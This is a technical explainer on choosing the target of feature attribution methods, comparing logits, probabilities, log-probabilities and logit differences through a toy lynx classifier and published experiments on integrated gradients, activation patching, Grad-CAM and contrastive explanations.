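# Choosing What to Explain in a Neural Network: Class Scores, Hidden Units and Behaviors

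## What an attribution method computes and where the target enters

A feature attribution method explains a single output of a machine-learning model. It takes one number that the model computed, such as a photograph's score for the class "lynx", and divides it among the pixels, words or internal units that may have caused it. Each receives a share, which is positive if it raised the number and negative if it lowered it. Researchers developed many of the standard methods in the 2010s, mainly for image classifiers, and now apply them to language models, game-playing agents and the reward models used to train chatbots. Developers use the shares to find out why a prediction went wrong, and safety researchers use them as evidence about a model's goals.

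Before applying an attribution method, the user has to choose which number to explain. In image classification this choice is easy to overlook because the number is usually the score of the correct class. There is no such default for a language model that writes a page of text, and different choices can give different explanations of the same behavior.

### Layers, logits and softmax

A neural network computes its output in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights learned in training, often adds constants (biases), and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The list a layer produces for a given input is its activation, and each entry is a hidden unit. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A language model has one logit for every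 token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

A toy classifier small enough to work out by hand has three inputs, which measure how much fur, how much ear tuft and how much snow a photograph shows. It has two hidden units and two logits:

- h1 = ReLU(2·fur)
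- h2 = ReLU(tufts + snow)
- lynx = h1 + h2
- cougar = 1.5·h1

In a photograph where fur, tufts and snow all equal 1, both hidden units equal 2. The lynx logit is then 4 and the cougar logit 3, so softmax gives the lynx a probability of about 73%. Fur counts for both animals, but snow counts only for the lynx. A classifier learns this sort of shortcut when most of its training photographs of lynxes have snow in them.

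The *target*, written F, is a function that takes the input and returns the single number to explain. Standard definitions differ on what that number is. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, let F range between 0 and 1, as a probability does. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the field, use the logit of one class.

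*Candidate causes* are the things that can receive a share. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) sort them into input features, internal components and training examples. Shares for training examples concern how training shaped the model, while shares for input features and internal components concern how the finished model arrived at one output.

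### Gradient times input

The gradient of F with respect to an input $x_i$ is the rate at which F changes when that input moves a little. On its own it answers a question about sensitivity. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments, one returning 1.05 times the money put in and the other 10 times. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, and anyone with a spare dollar should follow them. But suppose the investor had put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second. Then the first accounts for 105,000 dollars of the final capital and the second for 10,000. To get from the rate to the contribution, multiply by the amount:

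$$A_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

This is gradient times input. In the toy classifier, the gradients of the lynx logit are 2 for fur, 1 for tufts and 1 for snow. All inputs equal 1, so the logit of 4 divides into 2 from fur, 1 from tufts and 1 from snow.

Attribution by the gradient at the input fails where the function is flat. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit even though it is the only input.

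### Integrated gradients and completeness

Their remedy, integrated gradients, needs a *baseline* x′: a reference input that stands for the absence of the candidate causes, such as a black image. The method travels in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance each input has moved:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

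In the flat example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average gradient of one half by the distance of 2 gives x an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in f. In practice, software replaces the integral with a sum, which Sundararajan and colleagues report takes 20 to 300 calls to the network.

That the shares add up to the whole change is the property of *completeness*:

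$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, applied along the path, and holds when F is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to the size and sign of a share. For example, a share of 2 represents two units of the target.

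Completeness fixes only the sum of the attributions. Take the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x1, because x1 is the smaller number along the path from baseline to input. Another method switches the inputs on one at a time, averages over the possible orders, and gives each input one half. Both methods satisfy completeness here, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective".

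In the toy classifier, with a baseline of 0 for every input, integrated gradients again returns fur 2, tufts 1, snow 1, the same as gradient times input. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* that the two methods agree, from a zero baseline, for ReLU networks without biases. In such a network, doubling the input doubles the output, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line from zero to the input, and averaging it along that line changes nothing. Their result also covers functions that grow with a higher power of the input, where the two methods can differ. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), doubling both inputs quadruples the output. Gradient times input gives 1 to each input, which adds up to twice the actual change in output, while integrated gradients gives one half to each.

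Changing the baseline changes the shares even when the model stays the same. Sarpong and Commey show this for the same product. From (0, 0), the inputs split the credit evenly, while from (1, 0), all of it goes to x2, the only input that changes. If the toy classifier's baseline is a snowy scene with no animal, the lynx logit there is 1, the change to explain is 3, and the shares are fur 2, tufts 1 and snow 0. Each division is correct for its own baseline. Choosing a baseline is harder for text because no sentence is obviously blank. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, lists all-zero embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens), padding tokens, average embeddings and random text among the options. The toy classifier's baseline stays at 0 from here on.

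### Activation patching

Gradients estimate what a change would do, but one can also make the change and measure its effect. The simplest way is occlusion, which sets one input to zero, runs the model again and records the drop in the target. In the toy classifier the drops are 2, 1 and 1, the same numbers as before, because that classifier is linear for non-negative inputs. Ancona and colleagues prove that the shares match the effect of removing every possible group of inputs if and only if the model behaves linearly on the task. In their experiments, a very shallow classifier of film reviews came close to behaving linearly.

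*Activation patching* carries the idea inside the network. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite the activation of one component with the saved one.

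If the third run moves the answer from Rome toward Paris, that component carries some of the information that distinguishes the two prompts. The usual score is the change the patch causes divided by the total gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery.

Which components patching can find depends on the pair of inputs. Suppose the corrupted photograph in the toy example lacks only the tufts. Then h2 falls to 1 and the lynx logit to 3. Patching h2 brings the logit back to 4. h1 supplies half of the logit, but patching it has no effect because both photographs show the same fur. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* with prompts about Angela Merkel and Joe Biden as leaders of their countries. Patching between the two prompts will find components that deal with who the person is, but will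 miss any that only register that the answer should be a country.

Measured effects do not have to add up to the total change in the output. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish patching clean activations into a corrupted run, which tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behavior, from patching corrupted activations into a clean run, which tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results, as the product x1·x2 shows. Restoring either input alone from (0, 0) leaves the output at 0. Removing either input alone from (1, 1) lowers the output by 1, so the two effects sum to 2 even though the total change is 1. Integrated gradients assigns one half to each input, which adds up to the total change but matches neither experiment.

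Patching and gradients differ mainly in how much computation they need. Patching takes a separate run for every component, whereas a gradient gives estimates for all of them at once. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend attribution patching, a gradient-based approximation, to speed up the search in large models. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that overwriting an activation, especially with zero, can put the network in a state that normal inputs never produce.

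Patching requires a target, just as gradient methods do. Zhang and Nanda patched attention heads, components that move information between tokens, in the small language model GPT-2 while it completed sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to". Two heads were already known to make the model less likely to choose the correct name, "Mary". With the same corrupted prompts, patching identified only one of these heads when the target was the probability of "Mary", but both when the target was the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John".

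### Linear targets as vectors

The lynx logit is h1 + h2, which is the same as multiplying the activation (h1, h2) entry by entry with the vector (1, 1) and adding up. That vector is one row of the output matrix. Other targets differ only in the vector, or *direction*, onto which they project the activation:

| Target | Direction on (h1, h2) | Value when h1 = h2 = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lynx logit | (1, 1) | 4 |
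| Cougar logit | (1.5, 0) | 3 |
| Lynx logit minus cougar logit | (−0.5, 1) | 1 |
| Hidden unit h2 | (0, 1) | 2 |
| A made-up probe | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.8 |

A logit difference is a difference of two rows of the output matrix, and a hidden unit is a coordinate axis. A probe is a vector that a researcher fits so that projecting activations onto it separates those with some property from those without it. Many reward models also end in a vector, the reward head, which turns the last activation into a score for a response. In large language models, a normalization step rescales the activation just before the output matrix, so Heimersheim and Nanda call the logit difference a direction only "up to layer norm".

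For a direction w, the target is F = w·h(x), and w is the only place where the choice of target enters the calculation. To compute the gradient, software starts with w at the chosen layer and works backward to the inputs through the earlier layers, which are the same for every w. Integrated gradients is also linear in the target, so the shares for a weighted sum of targets are the same weighted sum of the individual targets' shares. In the toy classifier, fur has a share of 2 in h1, while tufts and snow each have a share of 1 in h2. For any direction (w1, w2), the shares are therefore 2·w1 for fur, w2 for tufts and w2 for snow. Every linear target at this layer gives tufts and snow equal credit because h2 has already added them together, so changing w cannot reveal whether the classifier looks for tufts specifically.

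Hidden units in large networks often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them awkward both as targets and as candidate causes. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large learned stock:

$$h \approx b + \sum_j f_j d_j$$

Here $b$ is a constant, each direction $d_j$ is an SAE feature, and most of the strengths $f_j$ are zero for any one input. In the usual design, $f_j$ is a projection of $h$ plus a constant, passed through a ReLU. A feature is therefore a linear target while active and has zero gradient otherwise. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) uses such features in GPT-2 Small to trace what contributes to a logit or to a feature earlier in the network.

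Probabilities do not fit the scheme because softmax mixes all the logits, so the effect of raising one logit depends on the starting values. With two classes at equal logits, adding 2 to one of them raises its probability from 50% to 88%, and adding another 2 raises it only to 98%. The methods still run, since a probability has a gradient, but the direction behind that gradient differs from input to input. Judged behaviors, such as deception or refusal, fit even less well because a person or a second model identifies them by reading sampled text. Ordinary gradients do not pass through the sampling of discrete tokens, and no single activation represents the verdict. The remaining option is to change something, generate new answers and count how many show the behavior.

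### What is explained, what is held fixed and what may receive credit

A hidden unit can either receive a share of an attribution or be its target. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives the two cases different names. Layer attribution divides the model's output among hidden units, and neuron attribution divides one hidden unit's activation among the inputs. In the toy classifier, layer attribution assigns 2 of the lynx logit's 4 points to h2. Neuron attribution with h2 as the target divides its activation of 2 into 1 for tufts and 1 for snow. "The h2 attribution" could mean either, but only neuron attribution explains what makes h2 fire.

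Holding an input fixed can give the other inputs different credit than letting it vary and leaving it out of the results. The function x1·x2 at (1, 1), with zero as the baseline, again serves as an example. If x1 stays at 1 while x2 moves up from 0, x2 gets a credit of 1. If both move up from 0 and the analyst reports only x2, its credit is one half. A heat map showing only x2 differs only in scale between the two cases.

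The choice of which inputs can receive credit matters in language models because the text a model has already written is part of its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), which specifies an attribution question in five parts, gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The target is the score of "noir". If every earlier token can receive credit, most of it goes to "Le chien est", which does help to predict the next word. If the French words stay fixed and only the prompt can receive credit, the credit concentrates on "black". Someone who wants to know where the meaning of "noir" came from needs the second setting and would draw the wrong conclusion from the first.

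An attribution method can also hold a network's internal decisions fixed, even when they are not candidates for credit. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. The selection of sub-networks jumps along the path from baseline to input, and the gradient misses these jumps, so completeness fails. When the selection was free to change, the median gap between the sum of the shares and the true change in the target was 121% of that change at 50 steps and 47% at 200. When the selection was frozen at its value for the real input, the gap was 37% at 50 steps and 17% at 200. The incomplete shares still had some value, since deleting tokens in the order of their attributions in the unfrozen model beat a random order on 91% of the targets.

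## One class score on three scales: logit, probability and log-probability

The toy classifier labels the photograph "lynx", and its score for that class can be expressed as a logit, a probability or a log-probability. These are different targets for attribution, even though all three rank the classes in the same order for any one photograph. Attribution methods work with changes in the target, and an input that raises the lynx logit can lower the lynx probability.

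### Three gradients

Let $z_c$ be the logit of class c and $p_c$ its probability. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

$$\log p_c = z_c - \log\sum_k e^{z_k}$$

The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logits' gradients, with each class weighted by its probability. The two gradients are therefore

$$\nabla \log p_c = \nabla z_c - \sum_k p_k \nabla z_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla p_c = p_c\,\nabla \log p_c$$

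An input that raises a class's logit gets credit for the logit, but it gets credit for the log-probability only if it raises that logit by more than it raises the probability-weighted average of all the class logits.

In the toy classifier, the lynx logit works out to 2·fur + tufts + snow and the cougar logit to 3·fur. At the photograph the lynx has probability 0.731 and the cougar 0.269, so the weighted average of the gradients is 2.269 for fur and 0.731 each for tufts and snow. All inputs equal 1, which makes each gradient equal to gradient times input:

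| Target | Fur | Tufts | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx logit | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Lynx log-probability | −0.269 | 0.269 | 0.269 |
| Lynx probability | −0.197 | 0.197 | 0.197 |

Fur is the largest contributor to the lynx logit, but it lowers the lynx probability and log-probability. Both results are correct because removing the fur would lower the lynx logit from 4 to 2 and the cougar logit by more, from 3 to 0, so the lynx probability would rise from 73% to 88%.

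The last two rows differ only by the factor 0.731, which is the same for every input, so any method that uses the gradient at a single point ranks inputs identically for the probability and the log-probability. Lerma and Lucas (2023) give an example with heat maps of an image classifier in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* The probability and log-probability maps were almost indistinguishable for two methods that take gradients at one point, but differed for a method that adds up gradients along a path.

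A path method can rank features differently for the probability and the log-probability because $p_c$ changes between the baseline and the input. Suppose that in a different classifier, only the tufts matter over the first half of the path, raising the lynx probability from 1% to 10%, and only the snow matters over the second half, raising it from 10% to 90%. With the probability as the target, integrated gradients assigns 0.09 to the tufts and 0.80 to the snow. With the log-probability as the target, it assigns ln 10, or 2.30, to the tufts and ln 9, or 2.20, to the snow, which reverses the ranking. This cannot happen in the toy classifier, where every gradient along the path is a multiple of (−1, 1, 1).

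### Saturation

A probability cannot rise above 1, however much evidence the input contains. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) shows how this limit affects attributions. The paper's method, DeepLIFT, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a baseline input and passes the difference back through the network in a way that satisfies completeness. The paper's example has one logit, y = x1 + x2, and its output is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^−y), the two-class version of softmax. At the baseline, both inputs are 0 and the output is 0.5.

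With x1 = 50 and x2 = 0, the output is practically 1, and x1 gets a share of 0.5. With x1 = 100 and x2 = 100, the output is still practically 1, and each input gets 0.25. x1's share halves even though its value doubles, because completeness requires the shares to sum to 0.5 in both cases. On the logit scale, x1 gets 50 in the first case and 100 in the second. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore prefer to explain the logit for comparing shares across examples.

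The gradients of the probability and log-probability also saturate as the class's probability p approaches 1. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits, and the gradient of the log-probability is (1 − p) times that same gradient. At p = 0.999, both factors are about 0.001. Language models are often this certain, for instance about the second half of a long word. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) cites vanishing gradients on confident next-token predictions as a reason to attribute logits.

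Another remedy is to use the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). Its gradient is the log-probability's gradient divided by 1 − p, so the small factor cancels. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which assigns shares to training examples, proposes this score because the ordinary training loss can suppress the signal from tokens the model predicts confidently. In the toy classifier, the log-odds is the lynx logit minus the cougar logit, which makes the cougar an explicit foil (the alternative output for comparison). The shares are −1, 1 and 1.

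At the other end of the range, where p = 0.001, the probability's factor is again about 0.001 but the log-probability's is 0.999. This matters when researchers synthesize an input that strongly activates a class, a technique called activation maximization, because the process starts from noise that resembles no class at all. Tan (2024), in *DAM*, compared the three scales on 3D shapes made of points. A diffusion model, which turns noise into shapes step by step, received the gradient of a classifier's score for a class such as "airplane" as guidance. Two of the measures were how often the classifier recognized the finished shape as the intended class, and how representative and varied the shapes were, on a scale whose lowest value is 1:

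| Target | Recognized as the intended class | Representativeness and variety |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.0% | 1.05 |
| Probability | 99.7% | 1.13 |
| Log-probability | 61.5% | 1.78 |

The airplanes made with the logit had many stray points, and those made with the probability were malformed. A shape can evidently get a high class score without looking much like an airplane. The log-probability produced the best shapes but also more failures. On one measure of distance from real shapes, the probability (0.011) came close to the log-probability (0.009), while the logit was at 0.049.

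### Adding the same function to every logit

The logit avoids saturation but has a defect of its own. If every logit rises by the same amount t, softmax multiplies the top and bottom of its fraction by $e^t$, and the factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_c+t}}{\sum_k e^{z_k+t}} = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

This is the *shift invariance* of softmax. The amount t can be any function of the input, as long as it is the same for all classes.

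Suppose someone adds 5·snow to both logits of the toy classifier. For the photograph, the logits rise from 4 and 3 to 9 and 8, and the lynx probability stays at 73.1%. The probabilities for every other photograph are also unchanged, so the classifier's decisions depend on snow exactly as much as before. But the lynx logit now divides into 2 for fur, 1 for tufts and 6 for snow, and an analyst who looked only at that logit would conclude that the altered classifier identifies lynxes mainly by the snow.

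Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that the logits and logit gradients of single classes are "meaningless on their own". Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrate the algebra on the image classifier VGG19 with Grad-CAM, a common method for drawing heat maps. Grad-CAM starts from the channels of a late layer. Each channel is a coarse map of where some pattern occurs in the image. Grad-CAM weights each channel by the average gradient of the target with respect to that channel, adds the weighted channels and drops negative values.

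Lerma and Lucas added ten times the summed activation of the units at the top-left position of VGG19's last pooling layer to all of the network's logits. This could not change the probabilities, because every logit increased by the same amount. On a picture with a soccer ball, the original network's logit map located the ball, but the altered network's logit map highlighted the top-left corner. The altered network's map also highlighted that corner for the class "maze" in the same picture, and in another picture with a dog. The probability maps were the same before and after the change.

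They point out that anyone with access to a model repository could make such a change and that it would be hard to notice, since the outputs stay the same. More training would not remove it, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and no error signal reaches the added term. The altered map also looks like one from a classifier that relies on a shortcut, such as recognizing horses by a watermark in the corner of the photograph. A logit map would highlight the corner in both cases, but only the classifier with the shortcut depends on the corner for its answer.

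Logit maps of ordinary networks usually highlight the right object, even though the logit is arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest an explanation, which is to read $e^{z_c}$ as proportional to how common an image is among images of class c. The logit's gradient then shows how to make an image more typical of its class, while the probability's gradient shows how to make it easier to distinguish from other classes. For example, fur makes a photograph more typical of lynxes but doesn't help rule out a cougar.

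They tested the idea by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra penalty that pulled this implied distribution toward the real one. The gradients became more structured and worked better as explanations, but accuracy fell from 78.0% to 72.2%. Training that pushed the two distributions apart had the opposite effect on the gradients. So a clear logit map may reflect what the network has learned about how lynxes look in general, rather than how it chooses between a lynx and a cougar.

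One can also keep the logit and remove the arbitrary part. Shrikumar and colleagues propose subtracting an input's mean contribution to all classes from its contribution to the class of interest:

$$C'_{i,c} = C_{i,c} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} C_{i,k}$$

Here $C_{i,c}$ is the contribution of input i to the logit of class c, and n is the number of classes. In the toy classifier, fur contributes 2 to the lynx logit and 3 to the cougar logit. The mean is 2.5, so fur's normalized share for the lynx is −0.5. Tufts and snow get 0.5 each. Adding 5·snow to both logits no longer changes the shares, and they do not shrink as the classifier becomes more certain.

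*Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) applies the same correction to language models. It projects each component's output onto the target token's row of the output matrix minus the average row over the vocabulary, so that a component's credit reflects the token's probability instead of its raw logit. This works only approximately, because the log-probability subtracts an average weighted by probability, whereas this average weights every token equally, however improbable. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", a component that raises the logits of all city names equally would get nearly full credit for "Paris", because most of the vocabulary is not cities. But if the model has already put almost all of its probability on cities, that component barely changes the probability of "Paris".

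### The case for probabilities and its exceptions

Lerma and Lucas argue that attribution methods should generally use scores taken after softmax. For a photograph of class c, the usual training loss is −log $p_c$. The gradient of $p_c$ alone is enough to determine how an input affects this loss, whereas the logit scale requires the gradients of every class. Using probabilities also makes it less likely that two networks with the same outputs will give very different attribution maps.

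The dispute is over which numbers count as the network's output. Someone who regards the logits as the output, and softmax as a convenient way to display them, can argue that the altered VGG19 is a different model and that its logit map is correct for that model. Lerma and Lucas reply that no common training procedure treats logits this way, since even the loss functions that accept logits apply softmax internally. Their view seems better for explaining a decision, because although the altered logit does depend on the corner of the image, nothing the classifier does afterwards depends on that part of the logit.

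They allow for exceptions. Grad-CAM takes its gradients at one point, where the probability may be flat, so it may work better with logits. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a whole path, including the stretch where the probability rises, so it can use probabilities.

Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves a theorem that accounts for both the benefit and the exception. Let $E_k$ be the Grad-CAM map for the logit of class k, before negative values are dropped. The map for the probability of class c is then

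$$E_c^{\text{prob}} = p_c \sum_{k\neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

Grad-CAM's map is linear in the gradient, so the formula follows from the gradient of the probability given earlier. The formula subtracts each rival class's map from the map of class c, giving more weight to more probable rivals. In Cai's example, a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, the logit map for "tiger cat" also highlights the dog. The probability map does not, because the subtraction removes regions that also support "boxer".

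The same formula shows that the map disappears when the network is nearly certain of class c, because every $p_k$ in the sum is then close to zero. In Cai's other example, the classifier ResNet-18 gives the class "axolotl" a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The logit map highlights the animal, but the probability map does not.

Cai adds the two scores and uses $z_c + \log p_c$ as the target. If the other classes' probabilities are near zero, the logit map remains. Otherwise, the subtraction still pulls the map toward the target class. The combined score highlights the correct animal in both examples. But it is not shift invariant because it contains a raw logit, so its map would also be drawn to the corner on the altered VGG19.

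### How much the scale matters in practice

Nguyen measured the effect of the scale on OLMoE, the mixture-of-experts model from the completeness experiment. The model answered 120 questions from a public dataset in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen applied integrated gradients, from a baseline of all-zero embeddings, to the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same answer tokens, and compared how the three targets ranked the tokens of the prompt. A rank correlation of 1 would mean an identical order:

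| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the five highest-ranked tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

On average, two or three of the top five prompt tokens stay in the top five when the scale changes. The order changes about as much as it did when Nguyen kept the model's own earlier words from receiving credit, which gave a correlation of 0.63.

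The probability and log-probability have the lowest correlation, but they would agree perfectly if the method used the gradient at a single point, so the disagreement must come from the path. The log-probability gives much more weight than the probability to the part of the path where the answer token is still unlikely. Some of the disagreement may also be numerical error, since completeness already fails on OLMoE and most of the rise in a probability can happen within a few steps.

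One way to judge which of several rankings is better is to test them on a prediction whose main cause is known in advance. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) built such a test in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*. They trained image classifiers with a backdoor, so that adding a small pattern, the trigger, makes the network choose a class picked by the attacker. An attribution method then explains that class's score on an image containing the trigger. The test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean image and checks whether the network still chooses the attacker's class. It also measures what fraction of the trigger the highest-ranked pixels cover.

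They ran nine methods on three image datasets. Grad-CAM-type methods tended to do better with probabilities, and path methods, including integrated gradients, did better with logits. Methods that use the plain gradient at the input did better with logits in some cases and with probabilities in others, though logits helped them locate the trigger. Lerma and Lucas recommend the opposite for Grad-CAM and path methods. Their advice rests on the algebra and a few example maps, so the benchmark is better evidence of performance, at least at finding triggers. The Grad-CAM result fits Cai's theorem, since subtracting the maps for rival classes should help to isolate the trigger whenever the network is not too certain.

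The gap between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of classes grew. Yang and colleagues attribute this to softmax spreading probability more evenly over many classes. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a network with 1,000 classes gave the axolotl prediction a probability close to 1. Their three datasets also differ in image size and content, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

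For path methods, a more recent experiment favors the probability over the logit. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces a variant of integrated gradients that normally explains the probability. Switching it to the logit worsened its score in all nine combinations of three datasets and three classifiers, by 0.129 on average. The paper's explanation is that saturated logits have tiny or unstable gradients, which is odd, because the saturation comes from softmax, not the logit. The 2026 experiment and the backdoor benchmark also score methods differently. The 2026 experiment replaces pixels in ordinary photographs, where evidence for several classes overlaps, whereas the backdoor benchmark tests whether a method finds one planted pattern that overrides everything else in the image. A path method could do well on one of these tasks with logits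 and on the other with probabilities.

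## Explaining one output against another

Someone who asks why a classifier labeled a photograph "lynx" usually has an alternative in mind. A person who took the animal for a cougar wants to hear about the ear tufts, while a person who sees only snow wants to know where the animal is. The philosopher Peter Lipton pointed out in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) that "why P?" often means "why P rather than Q?" An attribution method can answer the second question if its target includes Q, which is called the foil.

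### The logit difference

The usual target for such a question is the logit difference, which is the logit $z_c$ of the actual output minus the logit $z_f$ of the foil. Both probabilities have the same softmax denominator, so it drops out of their ratio:

$$z_c - z_f = \log\frac{p_c}{p_f}$$

A logit difference of 3.5 means that the actual output is about 33 times as probable as the foil, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) calculates for a pair of names. Unlike a probability, the difference does not saturate. Adding the same constant to every logit also leaves it unchanged, so it avoids the additive shift that Oh and Noh's *Beyond Softmax* lists among the basic distortions of class heat maps.

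In the toy classifier, the lynx logit minus the cougar logit is −fur + tufts + snow. Now suppose the classifier has another class, "snowy pines", with the logit 1.5·h2, because pointed branches activate h2 just as ear tufts do. For the photograph, this logit is 3, the same as the cougar's. The shares are:

| Target | Fur | Tufts | Snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lynx logit | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
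| Lynx minus cougar | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lynx minus snowy pines | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

The lynx logit is one higher than the logit of either foil, but every share of that difference changes sign from one foil to the other. Fur is evidence against a lynx when the alternative is a cougar and evidence for one when the alternative is a clump of trees.

For photographs, *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the classes "passenger car" (a railway carriage) and "locomotive". Rails are evidence for both, so they can raise both logits without helping to decide between the two, and subtracting one logit from the other removes their contribution. The remaining evidence may be a shortcut. The paper also mentions classifiers that told huskies from wolves solely by whether there was snow in the background. The husky logit of such a classifier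 could still depend heavily on ears and fur, but their contributions would cancel when the wolf logit is subtracted, leaving the snow.

### Making classes compete for each pixel

Walter, Vreeken and Fischer (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, call the use of logits as targets a main cause of heat maps that highlight relevant and irrelevant regions alike. Their remedy compares the maps of several classes. The first version of the paper, *Now you see me! A framework for obtaining class-relevant saliency maps* (2025), sets out the procedure:

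1. Choose a set of K classes and compute an attribution map $H_k$ for the logit of each, with any gradient-based method.
2. At each pixel, apply softmax across the classes. The weight of class c is $M_c = e^{H_c/0.1} / \sum_k e^{H_k/0.1}$.
3. Keep the pixel only if $M_c$ exceeds the equal share 1/K by more than 0.01, and multiply its attribution by $M_c$.

A pixel with an attribution of 0.8 for both "lynx" and "cougar" has a weight of 0.5 for the lynx if these are the only classes in the set. That is only an equal share, so the method removes the pixel. A second pixel, with 0.5 for the lynx and 0.3 for the cougar, has a weight of 0.88 and keeps an attribution of 0.44. Adding "bison" to the set, with an attribution of 0 at both pixels, lowers the equal share to one third. The first pixel still has a weight of about 0.5, so it now keeps an attribution of 0.4. The method can therefore show features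 that two related classes share, which subtraction would cancel. But its attributions no longer add up to a logit or a logit difference, so it loses completeness.

The final version reports improvements for 18 attribution methods on 7 network architectures, by up to a factor of two. The first version covers five methods and gives the details of one of the main tests, the grid-pointing game. Each of its 12,500 test images is a grid of four photographs, and a good map for one photograph's class should stay inside that photograph. These are the fractions of positive attribution that fell in the right quarter for the classifier ResNet-50, where a map with no preference would score 0.25:

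| Attribution method | Single class | With competition |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Gradient times input | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.35 | 0.89 |

Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals backward. Its large gain is consistent with another example in the paper, where its maps for "coffee mug" and "beer glass" are nearly identical until competition is added and the mug's map highlights the handle.

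The grid game favors the method, however, because the competing classes were the four in the grid. On ordinary photographs from the MS-COCO dataset, the same measure rose by only 0.04 on average. Walter and colleagues also ran an insertion test, which starts from a blurred image, restores the highest-ranked pixels first and tracks how soon the prediction returns. Scores for ResNet-50 rose by 0.01 or 0.02, while those for a vision transformer stayed the same or fell by as much as 0.08. Walter and colleagues attribute these results to the test giving higher scores to maps that cover the whole object. This is plausible, since a handle distinguishes a mug from a glass but may not be enough to recognize a mug in a blurred picture.

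One of their examples uses the toy classifier's two animals. The network gave a photograph of a cougar a 99% probability of being a cougar. Guided backpropagation highlighted one set of pixels for "cougar" and one for "lynx", and deleting either set reduced this probability to zero. With competition, deleting the cougar pixels still reduced it to zero, but deleting the lynx pixels only reduced it to 88%.

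The method still starts from logit maps, so its success is evidence against explaining one logit alone, not against using logits at all. The user chooses the rival classes, and they stay in the comparison however improbable they are, whereas in Cai's formula for the probability map they drop out when the network is certain.

### Contrastive explanations of language models

In *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues applied the idea to text classifiers. They projected a text's internal representation to keep only the features that separate two labels. They could then ask which label a given word favored, and against which alternative.

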